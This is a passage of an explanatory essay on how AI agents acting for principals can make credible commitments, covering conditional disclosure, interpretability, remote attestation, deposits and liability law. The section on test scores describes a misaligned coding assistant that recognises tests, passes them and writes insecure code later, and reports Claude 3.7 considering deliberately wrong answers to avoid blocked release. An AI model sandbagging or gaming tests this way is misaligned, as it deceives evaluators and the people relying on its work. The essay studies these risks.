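Country 2 could prevent the war by letting inspectors see its strong army. Country 1 would then offer it 70 points and keep 30, which is more than the 10 Country 1 can expect from fighting. But the inspectors would also discover a weak point in Country 2's defences. If Country 1 attacked there and did 20 points of damage, Country 2 would end up with 50 points. It can expect 70 from war, so it keeps the inspectors out.

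DiGiovanni and Clifton propose letting each side commit to revealing its secrets only if the other has committed to using them in an agreed way. Country 1 might commit to offering 75 points and leaving the weak point alone. Country 2 would then get 75 points instead of 70, and Country 1 would get 25 instead of 10. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such commitments can support any efficient outcome in which no player does worse than it would if the others punished it.

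In the rice sale, the seller's agent could use the same approach, revealing its $1.00 limit only to a buyer's agent that had committed to revealing its own limit and paying the midpoint between the two.

However, the model assumes that whatever the players disclose is true. This is reasonable for an army, since inspectors can count tanks, but nobody knows how to inspect an AI agent's objective in this way. Even a price limit is only as reliable as the evidence that the agent's principal set it.

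DiGiovanni and Clifton add that an agent would have to show that the code it shares governs its behaviour. Sharing the code could also reveal the secrets before the other side had met the conditions. They suggest putting copies of both agents in a secure box, where the copies can inspect each other but can report only what each side has agreed to release. If a copy tried to pass on anything else, the box would delete its contents. They acknowledge that neither current AI systems nor human institutions have the transparency and ability to commit that the model requires.

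### From source code to weights

Much of this theory was developed for short, readable programs. A language model's source code mainly describes how to combine an input with the model's weights, which are billions of numbers. Neither the code nor the weights display a utility function.

*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a survey of how advanced AI systems might make believable commitments, compares understanding a neural network to understanding a worm's brain. Researchers know how the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* connect, but still can't explain most of what the neurons do. A reader of the survey replied that the comparison is unfair, because researchers don't know the strengths of those connections. A counterparty that has a neural network's weights can at least run the network, even without understanding it.

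Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network represents internally and how it produces its outputs. Their methods could give a counterparty evidence, for example, that an agent's stated price limit differs from the one it is using. But a network may represent a goal without acting on it, just as some language models represented useful information about a game but failed to use it. Even a complete account of an agent's behaviour would be compatible with many goals. According to the survey, understanding an agent's decisions in general would probably not let others verify a particular commitment, especially if the agent was trying to mislead them.

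### Proving which model and prompt are running

It is easier to check whether B runs the model and prompt its principal claims. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, in which a program runs isolated from the rest of the machine. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) explains that such hardware can prove to outsiders who can't inspect the machine that the expected program is running, a process called remote attestation. *AI Identity* (2026) distinguishes this from methods that try to prove that a particular model produced a particular output.

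*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that work across organisations. Before an agent runs, the system compares its model, its tools and a hash of its system prompt with the approved versions, and refuses to run the agent if anything doesn't match. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and in practice any change to the text changes the hash. So far this is a simulation in which the software checks itself and doesn't produce signed proofs. The software also doesn't repeat the check when a request reaches another agent in a different organisation, where a counterparty would need it most.

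Many agents use a model that a large provider runs on its own computers. *VET Your Agent* (2025) concludes that trusted hardware isn't enough for such agents, because the provider would have to change the systems that serve its models, which is usually infeasible.

Where attestation works, it can solve some problems with published instructions. A principal couldn't publish one prompt and secretly use another, as long as the check took place when the agent acted. Attestation would also suit the three-step procedure for surrogate goals, because A could confirm that the software still includes all three steps.

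But a matching hash shows only that the prompt is the approved one. To learn what the prompt contains, A or someone it trusts has to read it, and the owner of the Honda Civic would never show a buyer a briefing that includes the minimum price. Even if A knows the model and the prompt, it still has to predict how the model will respond to the prompt. The models in Yadav and colleagues' sharing game all received the same instruction but followed it to very different degrees. Attestation may be most useful for showing A which test results apply to the agent it is facing.

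*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes certifying that the observed actions of an agent on a shared high-performance computer stay within limits derived from the job it has permission to do. A counterparty may find this more useful than a certificate for the agent's code, but it too concerns the agent's conduct and does not establish its objective.

### What a perfect test score is worth

A test is informative only if the agent behaves in the test as it will behave afterwards. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI coding assistant that must pass 1,000 tests before its developer releases it for 10,000 real tasks. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, and that a misaligned assistant writes insecure code in a random 1% of tasks. A misaligned assistant would then have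 only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing every test, so a perfect score would be almost conclusive evidence that the assistant is not misaligned.

This reasoning treats the 1% as fixed, but an assistant that pursues a goal might vary its behaviour. If it can recognise the tests, it can pass them all and write insecure code later, so a perfect score leaves the chance of misalignment at 50%. If it can't recognise the tests and wants to get as much insecure code as possible into real use, its best strategy is to write insecure code in about one in 1,000 tasks, which gives it a 37% chance of passing every test. A perfect score would then reduce the chance of misalignment only to about 27%.

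Sometimes the principal arranges the deception. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and temporarily reduced the emissions. A model may also react to a test without anyone arranging it. In one test, Claude 3.7 was told that a high score in biology would prevent its release. It recognised the test and considered giving wrong answers on purpose, but then answered correctly.

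A counterparty can make its tests hard to recognise by using real transactions, such as a small order on ordinary terms. But *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* warns that if the stakes rise over time, most agents will prefer to be honest while the stakes are low, whatever they intend to do later. One reader objected that if small honest deals persuaded nobody, dishonest agents would stop bothering with them, and such deals would become better evidence again. So a clean record in small deals is probably some evidence that an agent is honest, but it is a weak basis for trusting the agent in a very large deal.

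### Getting help with the checking

A could also rely on a third party better able to judge B. The survey describes a hypothetical arbitrator, an AI system with far more computing power than the parties, whose only task is to judge whether their commitments are sincere. If several agents built it together, none of them could easily bias it in secret. But it would have to cost less than the parties gained from the extra trade it made possible, and even a far more capable system might not be able to interpret a complicated neural network.

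Using a network of existing relationships might take fewer resources. Suppose A understands a broker's agent well because they share many software components, and the broker has dealt with B for years. A and B could then check their agreements through the broker. This works only where such links exist, and a new model from an unfamiliar developer may have none.

According to the survey, promises will probably also be easier to verify than threats, because the target of a threat has little reason to spend resources on helping to verify it. Surrogate goals face a similar difficulty. The threatener would have to check that the surrogate goal is genuine, but it gains no more by threatening that goal than by threatening the real one, so it might not check if doing so took even a few resources.

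Simple automatic devices avoid much of this trouble, because anyone can see how they work without understanding the agent. They can't represent complicated agreements, and they can go badly wrong if their designers overlook something. But many commercial promises are simple enough for them.

### Deposits and liability

A deposit is one such device. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, B always gains 1 point by defecting, since it gets 4 instead of 3 if A cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if A defects. If B's principal leaves more than 1 point with an escrow service, which keeps the deposit if B defects, cooperating becomes B's dominant action. A then doesn't have to work out what B expects A to do.

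A still needs a rough idea of how much B could gain by defecting. If B's training has made defecting worth 11 extra points to it, the deposit has to exceed 12. If the service detects only half of all defections, the deposit has to exceed 2 even for an ordinary B. B must also care about losing the deposit, which may belong to its principal rather than to B.

If the deposit goes to A when B cheats, it can protect A even if B doesn't care about losing it. In the trust game, a $15 deposit gives A a profit of $5 whether or not B returns the money, so A can invest without predicting what B will do. But B's principal has to tie up $15, which is more than A invests, and both sides have to trust the escrow service to recognise cheating.

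Deposits can also back threats. In the contract version of Chicken, B's principal could deposit more than 10 points and forfeit them if B swerves. Daring would then be B's dominant action, and A would have to choose between swerving and crashing.

The law can achieve much the same as a deposit, without tying up anyone's money in advance, by holding principals to whatever their agents agree. The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), a template for national legislation from the United Nations' trade-law commission, takes this approach. Under it, if the Civic agent accepted $11,800, the buyer could hold the owner to that price even though the briefing set a minimum of $12,000. A court would need to establish what the agent agreed and what happened next, which is usually much easier than establishing what the agent was trying to achieve. The rule also gives principals a reason to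 test their own agents, and principals can read the briefings and records that a counterparty never sees.

Instead of assessing the agent, the counterparty then has to find out who the principal is, whether the principal can pay, and whether a court can reach it. Liability also covers only what the agent has agreed to. If both agents dare in the contract version of Chicken, the contract lapses and neither principal has broken a promise.
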